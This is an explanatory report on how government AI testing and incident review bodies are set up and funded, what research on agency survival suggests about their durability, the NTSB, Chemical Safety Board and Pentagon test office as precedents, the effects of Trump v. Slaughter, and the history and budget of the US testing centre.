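# Government bodies that test AI systems and review AI incidents: how they are set up and whether they last

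## What these bodies do, what they need, and what is known about how agencies survive

Since 2023 several governments have set up central units to test advanced AI models. Their staff measure what a model can do, including how people could misuse it, and how it can fail. Britain and the United States announced their units in November 2023, and the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada have similar ones. Some governments also plan bodies that would investigate accidents and security breaches involving AI. Most of the units are small, and several have no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Since the 1970s political scientists have counted how often government agencies close, mainly in the United States, and their counts give a rough idea of how likely new units are to last.

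### Testing, reviewing and regulating

A testing body is a government unit that measures what AI models can do and how they can fail. Its staff might give a model the code of a common web server and see whether the model can find and exploit an unreported flaw. They care most about frontier models, the most capable of their time, and they want pre-release access, meaning use of a model before the public gets it. They have to ask the developer, the company that builds the model, for this access.

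An incident review body starts work after something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. The reviewers work out what instructions the agent had, what permissions the hospital had given it and why no alarm went off, and then recommend changes for everyone who uses such a tool. They don't punish anyone, partly because engineers talk more freely to people who cannot fine their employer. They may also study near misses, which are events that could have become incidents.

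A regulator can order a company to act or penalise it. In the hospital case, it could make the developer withdraw the tool until it is repaired. One office can do two of these jobs, but a developer has less reason to lend an unfinished model to testers who may later fine the company.

### Money, staff, authority and access

Public money usually comes as an appropriation, a sum that a legislature approves for a stated purpose, in most cases for one year. The legislature can refuse to approve it. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, describe how the new Republican majority in Congress denied the US Bureau of Mines its appropriation in 1995 and dismantled it within three months, eliminating more than 1,200 jobs. A budget request can also be cut before any legislator sees it, in Washington mainly by the Office of Management and Budget, the president's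 budget office. David Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, reports that only 9 per cent of the agencies he studied avoided the office's normal review. A unit inside a host body (a ministry, agency or research institute) must also compete for a share of the host's budget.

Staffing is a separate problem, because the people who can test a frontier model are largely the people developers want to hire. A testing body can struggle to hire or keep them if a personnel office refuses exceptions to civil-service pay scales, a president or minister freezes recruitment or dismisses people, or a developer pays more.

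A minister can open an office, but its legal powers over private companies must come from a law passed by the legislature. The most important power for an incident review body is the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. Courts can later narrow such powers or strike them down.

These bodies also need access to models and evidence. Where no law requires access, the developer decides whether testers get a model, which version, for how many days, and with which safeguards switched off. Incident reviewers are in a worse position, because the logs and messages they need are held by the company whose conduct is in question. Police and intelligence services can also withhold evidence. A well-funded unit without access can still test models already on public sale, which is useful but too late to affect their release.

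### Legal bases from weakest to strongest

The simplest way to rank legal bases is by who can undo them. A ministerial decision is the weakest because the next minister can reverse it with a signature. A US president's executive order ranks one step higher because a department head cannot revoke it, though a new president can on the first day in office.

A body has statutory footing when a law passed by the legislature establishes it and sets out its duties, so a minister or president alone cannot abolish it. Lewis points out that to end a statutory agency in the United States, opponents must win over the committees that authorised it, the committees that fund it, majorities in both chambers and the president. Statutory footing does little to protect the agency's budget for the following year.

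The strongest legal basis also limits dismissal, so that leaders serve fixed terms and can be removed only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The US Supreme Court partly ended this protection on June 29, 2026. It held six to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, and it overruled the 1935 precedent on which such restrictions rested. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions now likely serve at the president's pleasure. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing that institution's distinct history.

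It is unsettled how far this ruling applies to a body that only tests or investigates. The majority's reasoning depends on "executive power", which an agency exercises when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties by issuing rules for them, judging their cases or suing them. A unit that measures models and publishes results does none of these things. The same is arguably true of an incident review body that only recommends, though the power to subpoena private parties could change the answer. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, which offer little support for exempting an AI review board.

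Congress still has some weaker tools. It can require Senate consent to appointments, a supermajority vote before a commission acts, or a quorum (a minimum number of members present). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, already has a quorum rule. But a quorum rule can also backfire, because a president can stop the board's work without changing the law by dismissing enough members and leaving their seats empty.

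The ranking also depends on the country. Lewis remarks that legislating is much easier in parliamentary systems, so a new majority can more easily repeal what the old one enacted. In Britain, then, creating a body by statute instead of ministerial decision probably adds less protection than the equivalent step does in the United States. According to work by Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell that Lewis cites, founders in two-party parliamentary systems instead make abolition politically awkward by delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and organising the beneficiaries.

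### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection written into rules: fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a separate budget. Actual independence is the freedom in practice to choose what to test or investigate and to publish the findings.

A body can be more or less independent in practice than its legal protections suggest. Lewis cites a study by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast which found that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board in about two years on average by filling seats as they fell vacant. The board is a commission whose members serve fixed terms, which should limit a president's influence. A unit with no legal protection may choose its own tests and publish what it likes because the minister finds it useful, but it can lose that freedom in a reshuffle.

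### Four kinds of survival

A body is durable if it keeps its existence, task, staff and access when governments or priorities change. "Survival" can refer to the name, the organisation, the task, or the capacity to do the task well, and a body can keep one and lose another. The US testing centre has worked under three names so far. Losing a name is the least serious of these losses, but a new name sometimes comes with a new task.

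*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes how Congress targeted two agencies in the same department, the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service, with very different results. The Bureau lost its staff and most of its functions, whereas most of the Biological Service's people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, although it lost its name and separate organisation. Transfers like this are much more common. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways and road haulage, it created a new board inside the Department of Transportation to do the commission's remaining work.

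An agency can also lose its capacity to work while it still formally exists. Its budget may shrink to almost nothing, or it may have no members left, as happened to the US Cyber Safety Review Board when the government dismissed them all in January 2025. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, call this de facto termination. They left it out of their analysis because they judged it rare and often a prelude to formal closure. It may be less rare among units of a few dozen specialists, where a handful of resignations can reduce capacity as much as a budget cut does in a large agency.

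### The hazard rate

Researchers on agency survival work mostly with the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies are founded together and five close in the first year, the hazard that year is 5 per cent. If ten of the remaining 95 close in the second year, the hazard is 10.5 per cent. If five of the remaining 85 close in the third, it is 5.9 per cent, which is higher than in the first year because the same number of closures came from a smaller group. In continuous time, the hazard rate is h(t) = g(t) / [1 − G(t)], where G(t) is the probability that an agency has ended by age t and g(t) is the rate at which G(t) grows.

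Small differences in an agency's yearly risk of closure add up. Lewis's 2002 data contain 251 closures in 6,550 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one calendar year), or just under 4 per cent a year. At a steady 4 per cent, 66 of 100 agencies would last ten years. Lewis estimated that a statute roughly halves the risk, which would increase the number of survivors to 82, and that a president of the opposing party raises the risk by roughly two thirds, which would reduce the number to 50.

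### What the counts found

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) was the first serious attempt to check the common belief that agencies almost never close. Lewis later wrote a 2002 article on agency closures in general, a 2003 book on how politicians design agencies, and a 2004 article on agencies that Congress shielded from the president. Lewis and Daniel Carpenter then used the same records to study the age at which agencies are most likely to close, and Boin and colleagues tested Lewis's conclusions on the agencies of Franklin Roosevelt's first term.

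| Study | Sample | Period | Closures | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 421 units in US executive departments | Units existing in 1923 or 1973 | 27, about 15% of the 1923 group | Comparison of the two dates |
| Lewis, 2002 | 426 US agencies | Created 1946–97 | 251 (59%) | Cox model of the yearly hazard |
| Lewis, 2004 | 423 US agencies | Created 1946–97 | 250 (59%) | Model of survival time, checked with Cox models |
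| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 US agencies, none designed as temporary | Created 1946–97 | 227 (57%) | Several hazard models compared |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations | Created 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 47 (75%) | Cox model with effects that vary by age |

(Lewis's 2002 article prints 62 per cent for its sample, but 251 of 426 is 59, the figure that The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives.)

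Kaufman's low figure comes mostly from how he drew his sample. He compared two years, so he could not count an agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950, which appears in neither. He also looked only at executive departments, and many of the units he studied did the core work of the state. Boin and colleagues note that Kaufman acknowledged the bias. Lewis took every agency that the official *United States Government Manual* listed as created after 1945, including the short-lived ones, and got a higher figure.

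Politics was a large part of the explanation. In the 2002 article, an agency's hazard of closure was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the one in office at its creation. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was split. It rose most, by 236 per cent, for agencies founded when one party held both and later faced with the other party holding both. Statutory agencies were about half as likely to close as those based on executive action, a difference Kaufman had not found.

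The 2004 article estimated how particular design features affected an agency's chance of lasting fifty years. That chance was 20 to 30 percentage points higher for agencies with a statute than for those without one. It was close to 60 per cent for agencies outside normal White House budget review, against 20 per cent for others. Fixed terms made much less difference, about 35 per cent against 25, and had the weakest statistical evidence. Rules that reserve seats for the opposition party more than doubled the odds. Agencies under a single head were about three times as likely as commissions to last fifty years, unless the commission had both fixed terms and party balance. This is relevant to incident review bodies, which are often boards.

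Lewis argues that a shielded agency drifts less towards the president's wishes and stays closer to what the middle of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close it. He assumes this link and does not demonstrate it. Alternatively, strong supporters may secure an agency both a good statute and a long life, with the statute itself contributing little to its survival. Lewis controlled for the type of agency and for divided government at its creation, which partly addresses this, but he had no direct measure of each agency's support.

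Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies based on an executive order were the least durable, and that those based on a departmental order lasted somewhat longer, even though a departmental order is legally easier to revoke. The difference is modest and not robust in every model. One possible reason for it is that an executive order associates an agency with the president who issued it, which makes the agency an early target for a successor.

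Carpenter and Lewis mainly studied how an agency's age affects its risk of being closed. The economist Anthony Downs had argued in the 1960s that the older a bureau is, the safer it is. Carpenter and Lewis reasoned that politicians hesitate to close a new agency because closure is expensive and practically irreversible, and because they know little yet about how the agency performs. They learn about its performance sporadically, from scandals and visible failures, and close it once these pass a certain threshold. An agency that gets through this period with few failures may never reach the threshold. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise to a peak and then fall, and the data broadly fit this pattern. The timing of the peak is less clear, because the article's abstract puts it at five years and its conclusion at twelve, while one of the models cannot distinguish year two from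 year five. Surprisingly, there were fewer closures when budget deficits were large, which fits the idea that closing an agency costs money in the short run.

Boin and colleagues found that the effect of a design feature can change as an agency ages. Among the New Deal organisations, having a board raised the risk of closure for roughly the first six and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Organisational independence, meaning a place outside any existing agency, followed the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. A new unit may therefore be safer inside an existing agency at first and outside it later. Clauses that set an expiry date had no statistically detectable effect on lifespan. A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 per cent of the organisations that closed, although the same party had founded them. The sample is only 63 organisations, all from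 one extraordinary period, so the exact turning points deserve little trust.

### Opponents and reputations

"The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", a 1989 essay by the political scientist Terry Moe, gives the best-known explanation of why agencies are built without the features that help them last. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes, quotes its thesis: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." In the American system, the supporters of a new agency rarely have the votes to create it alone, so they must compromise with others, including people who never wanted it. These opponents use their share of the design to make the agency weak. They may ask for narrow powers, slow procedures, divided authority, or a home in a department with other priorities. The supporters, for their part, fear losing the next election, so they bind the agency with detailed rules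 that a hostile successor cannot easily change, and these rules hamper the agency too.

On this view, supporters of a testing body may have to accept a weak mandate to get a statute passed. A developer that dislikes testing might agree to a permanent body if participation stays voluntary, and the supporters might accept those terms. The body's name and organisation would then be durable, but it would have very little access to AI systems.

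Carpenter's work on reputation suggests that agencies can gain protection that no legislature has to grant. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by many audiences. An agency that doctors, companies, journalists and legislators all regard as competent is risky to attack, and its leaders gain room to act as they think best. Salomonsen and Verhoest, in *How a Bad Bureaucratic Reputation Becomes ‘Toxic’*, summarise the theory as claiming that a good reputation protects an agency from interference in daily management and from political attack in a crisis. They focus more on how politicians punish agencies whose reputation has declined.

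Testing bodies have difficulty earning public credit because much of their best work is confidential. If a body finds a dangerous flaw before release and the developer fixes it, the public may never hear about it, while a failure that the testers missed will be in the news. The body's reputation therefore depends on a small audience of developers, officials and researchers.

### How far this applies to small technical units

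The closest precedent in the American data is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical and scientific questions from 1972 to 1995. It was created by statute and belonged to the legislative branch, so it was outside White House budget review, a feature with some of the best odds of survival in Lewis's figures. A new Republican majority closed it to save money. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans resented its expansion into fields outside its original charter, such as health care. One case proves little, but it shows that Congress can close an agency even if it does technical work and is insulated from the president.

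Lewis's percentages call for more caution when applied to AI units. He left out research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small for the government manual, and several of the AI units would be in one of those groups. He also found that regulators were almost twice as likely as other agencies to last fifty years (48 per cent against 25), but a body that only does testing lacks that advantage. His records stop in 1997, well before the Supreme Court weakened limits on dismissal, and every agency in them is American.

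The general direction of the findings probably carries over to these bodies better than the numbers do. A change of the party in power is dangerous for an agency, a statute helps it survive, and the early years after the founders' first enthusiasm are risky. The units founded in 2023 turn five in 2028. The older studies offer no guidance on access, because none of them measured whether an agency could obtain what it was supposed to examine.

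## Three older US safety bodies: the transport board, the chemical board and the Pentagon's test office

Bills to create an AI incident review body often copy the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Two less famous agencies are just as useful for comparison. The Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and toxic leaks at chemical plants, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work before soldiers depend on them. Congress created all three by statute, and all three still exist. But since 2025 the Trump administration has dismissed two members of the transport board, asked Congress to close the chemical board, and cut the test office's authorised civilian posts by about three quarters.

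### The transport board

The transport board started work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. Its members reached their own conclusions but relied on the department for money and administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator whose decisions the board most often had to examine. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door's lock and the cabin floor. The FAA did not order the changes and instead accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to fix the doors. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people.

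Congress took the board out of the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which came into force in 1975. Its stated reason was that investigators must be free to criticise other agencies, and that no agency can do this properly unless it is "totally separate and independent" from them. The act also loosened White House control over the board in a way that is rare among agencies. When the board sends the president's budget office a budget request, testimony or comments on a bill, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no official may insist on approving the text first.

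The board has five seats, and no more than three members may come from one party. The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms.

When an airliner crashes, the transport board sends a team within hours. Its specialists split into groups covering areas such as the engines, the flight recorders and the crew's procedures. The board employs only about 400 people and cannot keep an expert on every aircraft part, so it uses what it calls the party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and others with relevant knowledge to lend technical staff to the groups. The FAA has a right to take part, but lawyers and insurers are barred. The parties see the facts as they come in and may propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis. The board's members then vote on the probable cause, often more than a year after the accident.

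The obvious weakness of this system is that companies under suspicion help to gather the evidence. The board's main sanction is to exclude a company from an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California involving the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, because Tesla had published information before the investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had left voluntarily. Companies have a good reason to keep to the rules, because an excluded company loses early knowledge of what went wrong with its own product. An AI review body would probably need a similar arrangement, since a developer's logs can be hard to interpret without help from the engineers who built the system.

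The board can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. The Transportation Department must respond to its recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any it refuses. Federal law bars lawsuits for damages from using the board's reports, although courts may admit factual material that the investigators collected. Engineers can therefore speak a little more freely, and the board's vote on probable cause does not decide who pays damages. If the attorney general concludes that an accident was probably a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead in the investigation.

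In February 2026 the board publicly disagreed with House leaders about how to respond to one of its investigations, but it had no power to make the House agree. An army helicopter and an airliner had collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, and the board wanted aircraft to carry receivers that show pilots the traffic around them. The Senate passed a bill to require the receivers. The leaders of the House transport committee preferred their own bill, which the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, openly said fell short of the board's recommendations. The Senate bill then failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House.

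### The chemical board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and modelled it on the transport board. The new board could enter sites, issue subpoenas and recommend changes, but it could not fine anyone. The Clinton administration chose not to fund it and left chemical accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The board had no investigators until Congress funded it for fiscal year 1998, and it opened more than seven years after the law that created it.

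The board had about 40 employees and a budget of about $11 million when President Trump first proposed to abolish it in 2017. He repeated the proposal in every budget of his first term, and Congress funded the board each time. But the board lost most of its members, and only one of its five seats was filled from May 2020 until early 2022.

The proposals to close the chemical board returned in President Trump's second term. Because the board was created by statute, the administration tried to close it by asking Congress to stop funding it, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains. It requested zero dollars for fiscal year 2026. According to Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*, the administration wanted the board to start closing down during fiscal 2025 and to use its $844,145 emergency fund to cover the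 costs. Congress had set up the board to be independent, but the board's own budget document also requested no money, as the Spokesman-Review noted.

The White House budget office's stated reason for closing the board was that it duplicated capabilities the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration already had, as Control's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025) reports. This is partly true, because both agencies send inspectors to the same accidents. But those inspectors mainly check whether a company broke their agency's rules, and they are poorly placed to conclude that the rules themselves were inadequate. The board can reach that conclusion, and both agencies have drawn on its recommendations when writing new rules.

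Congress again declined to close the chemical board. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the final bill for fiscal 2026 gave the board $14 million, after the House had proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate by 82 to 15 on January 15, 2026. The board was a tiny item in a large package, so those margins don't measure support for the board alone. Still, a Republican Congress kept the board's funding when it could easily have left it out.

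A few months later, the president proposed $0 for the Chemical Safety Board, according to the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. It was the sixth attempt since 2017 to end the board's funding. A House subcommittee approved a little over $8.2 million, a cut of more than 41 per cent, *Safety+Health* reported before the full committee took up the bill in June 2026.

Even failed proposals to close the chemical board probably do some damage. An experienced chemical engineer has little reason to join a board that may close in September, and two-year investigations are hard to plan with funding approved one year at a time. The board has survived because enough members of Congress want it to exist, and it needs their support again every year.

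### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the test office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, members of both armed services committees described two of the scandals that led to the law (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The Senate approved the office 91 to 5.

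The military services still carry out most of the testing. The office decides whether their test plans are adequate, watches the tests and writes its own evaluation. Its director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective in combat. No AI testing body described so far has a comparable role in decisions to release a product. Unlike the two boards, the office is part of the department whose projects it examines.

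On May 27, 2025, Hegseth used that position to order the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), required that everyone else receive a dismissal notice within seven days. It also ended the office's support contracts, put its senior civilian leaders on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties.

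Sources give different starting figures for the test office's staff because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 94 people worked there before the reorganisation order, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts and found that they fell from 126 to 30.

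Hegseth argued that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. He did not claim a right to abolish the office or change its duties, and he promised in the memorandum that it would go on delivering its "core statutory function". This wording matters legally because the 1983 law required an office and a director but did not set the size of the director's staff.

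Former senior defence officials accepted part of his case, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*) that the cut could get weapons into the field faster but risked the loss of critical independent oversight. A year later, the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) similarly found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and were overseeing kinds of weapons they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contracts ended. Some of this evidence comes from the staff, who have an interest in showing that the office needs more people, but the loss of data access and the number of posts do not depend on their opinions.

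According to the committee members' letter, the audit also found that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes to 173. The office lost the senior civilian deputies who, the audit found, had provided continuity between administrations and had enough rank to deal with generals on more equal terms. The members complain that, as of May 2026, the department had produced no analysis to justify the cut.

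The effect on AI-enabled weapons is harder to establish. Before the cut, the office was preparing a manual on how to test them. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 says that staff had dealt with all the comments on the draft and expected to publish it by early fiscal 2025. But testers need time and specialist knowledge to use the manual, and the audit describes a shortage of both. In February 2026, the office's oversight list also included only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier", a Pentagon procurement route for weapons it wants to field quickly. Test staff told GAO they feared that the services might use this route to avoid testing. Software-heavy projects suit a fast route, so AI-enabled weapons may well be among those that get the least independent testing.

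Soon after the cut, Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2026 to require the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. The committee members wrote in August 2026 that the department was not complying. The administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds for 2027, according to Lebanon24's *The Pentagon Withholds Weapons Test Reports*, an Arabic summary of an article in the magazine Responsible Statecraft.

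The public can now see much less of the office's work as well. In March 2026 the office published its annual report as usual, signed by Quade, who was still only performing the director's duties. By the end of July the department had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website. According to Lebanon24's summary, the Pentagon's explanation is that adversaries could use AI to combine harmless-looking details from 25 years of reports and identify American weaknesses. The worry is plausible, and the Biden administration had also tried to restrict the reports before it gave way to public pressure. But the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling, and the committee members argue that Congress always intended the public to see it. AI testing bodies face the same problem, because a description of how a model fails can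 help someone exploit the failure.

### Dismissing board members

Members of the transport board appeared safer in their jobs than the test office's staff. The law allows the president to remove board members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", wording Congress has used for many commissions. Lawyers call this for-cause protection.

In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the board's vice chair, in a short email that gave no reason. Brown sued. While his case was pending, the Senate voted 50 to 45 to give the rest of his term to John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive. In March 2026 the White House also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member, reportedly over alleged misconduct involving alcohol. Funk (2026), in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*, reports that the dismissal left the board short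 of people while it had more than 1,000 investigations open.

Brown's case depended on another that began two months before his dismissal. In March 2025 the president fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which is not one of the permitted causes for dismissal. Slaughter won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered her case, then ruled against her on June 29, 2026.

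In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president, who needs other officials to help him carry out the laws. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that if the president could not dismiss those officials, he would be answerable to voters for decisions he did not control. The majority found that the commission uses executive power when it makes rules, issues in-house judgments and brings lawsuits, some of which have won penalties in the billions of dollars.

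The main obstacle was the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*, which rested on the theory that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts wrote that the Court had long ago abandoned the idea of partly executive powers. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule for ninety years when it built agencies. The majority considered that reliance the problem, saying Congress had used agencies' independence to increase its own influence at the president's expense. The three dissenting justices objected that the Constitution has no clause about dismissal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that the majority never explained where executive power ends.

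That last objection matters most for investigators. Before *Slaughter*, Congress could protect members of expert bodies that did not wield "substantial" executive power, and Brown's lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) argued that the transport board was such a body. Protection is now secure only for an agency that exercises "no part" of the executive power. A board that spends nearly all its time on investigations can fail this much stricter test because of a few minor duties.

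Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's suit on October 31, 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, she held that members of the transport board wield executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from dismissal. Twelve days earlier, the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar claim from a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, which judges labour disputes. A higher court could still disagree with Friedrich that investigators wield executive power, but for now members of the transport board, the best-known model for an AI review body, have lost their protection against dismissal.

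### What the ruling means for a new board

A board continues to exist after it loses this protection. In earlier cases the Court struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the agency's statute in force, so the transport board keeps its funding, its power to issue subpoenas and its right to send Congress testimony without having anyone clear it first. But its members take a greater risk when they use that right, because a chair who publicly opposes a bill that the president supports can now be fired the same day.

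Congress might try to design a new AI review board that passes the stricter test. It could leave out the transport board's duties that such a body would not need, such as hearing appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended and making rules about which accidents operators must report. That would strengthen the argument that the new board exercises no executive power. Subpoena power is harder to leave out, because without it the board would see only the logs that a developer chose to share, but a court could easily regard it as executive. Congress may therefore have to choose between protecting the board's members from dismissal by the president and letting its investigators compel companies to provide evidence.

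Putting an AI review body in the legislative branch may avoid this choice. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and he cited an older decision that separates the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that reported only to Congress might therefore have members with secure terms, and Congress could use its subpoena power to support an inquiry. But the body could not enforce anything against companies. It would also be outside the executive branch, whose police and intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence about serious computer break-ins and could be slow to share it.

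## The US testing centre: creation, money, staff and the attempt to make it permanent

Congress wrote the transport board, the chemical board and the Pentagon's test office into law, but it has never done the same for the US centre that tests AI models. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that develops measurement methods and technical standards, and no permanent law requires the commerce secretary to keep it. The centre has had three names in three years, and its budget has stayed at about $10 million a year. Members of Congress from both parties want to make it permanent, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

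### Founding and the first agreements

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, directed NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced models and required developers of the largest ones to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order did not create a testing body, but the department announced one two days later, the US AI Safety Institute, during the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park.

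Being based on a departmental decision, the weakest legal basis a government body can have, may have helped the institute survive. When President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the reporting duty ended, but the institute carried on because closing it would have taken a separate decision. This fits Carpenter and Lewis's finding that agencies based on departmental orders last somewhat longer than those based on executive orders, though a single case adds little to their statistics.

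NIST was a natural host because it is not a regulator and companies had worked with it on voluntary standards for decades. But the new institute was bound by NIST's pay scales and had to compete for a share of NIST's budget.

EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* records that the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. These agreements were the institute's only route to unreleased models. They first led to a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American and British institutes ran together. The US institute also ran a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations.

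The institute's other early job was to write guidance, which it did in NIST's usual way, by publishing a draft and inviting comments. One draft covered how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their models. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 members, sent comments to the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, in September 2024 (SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024)). The institute later issued a second draft.

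### What the two renamings changed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. It stayed inside NIST, which described its new role as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). Writing for an advocacy group, Chris MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

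That was mostly right. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and went on testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also gave its staff new tasks. They were to compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones, and represent the United States abroad in opposing what the department considered burdensome regulation of American technology. The last task is odd for a testing body, because the people who measure the risks of American models must also argue against foreign rules on them.

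The centre's later publications reflect its new priorities. It evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed by DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and then GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. All of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The centre therefore needed no agreement with the developers and could publish unflattering results without risking its access to American models.

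The centre also continued its other work. It carried out another joint exercise with the British institute, studied the security of AI agents, and agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models that federal agencies want to buy. According to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, the administration's AI Action Plan alone gave the centre 17 tasks.

The second renaming changed much less. In September 2026 President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and government offices followed. NIST retitled its general AI page, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

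"Superintelligence" here simply replaces "AI", although researchers normally use the term for a system far more capable than any human. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main other difference is that the older list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner, while the new one refers only to NIST staff. Under its new name, the centre has since issued draft guidance, open for public comment until February 22, 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a harmful task. At about the same time as the name change, the centre stopped publishing its evaluations and officials asked its staff to report informally to the White House. These changes were more important than the new name but unrelated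 to it.

### The budget, year by year

The US government's fiscal year runs from October to September and takes its number from the year in which it ends.

| Fiscal year | Money for the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Received |
| 2025 | $10 million | Received |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Approved by Congress in January 2026 |
| 2027 | $27 million | Requested by the president; Congress undecided |

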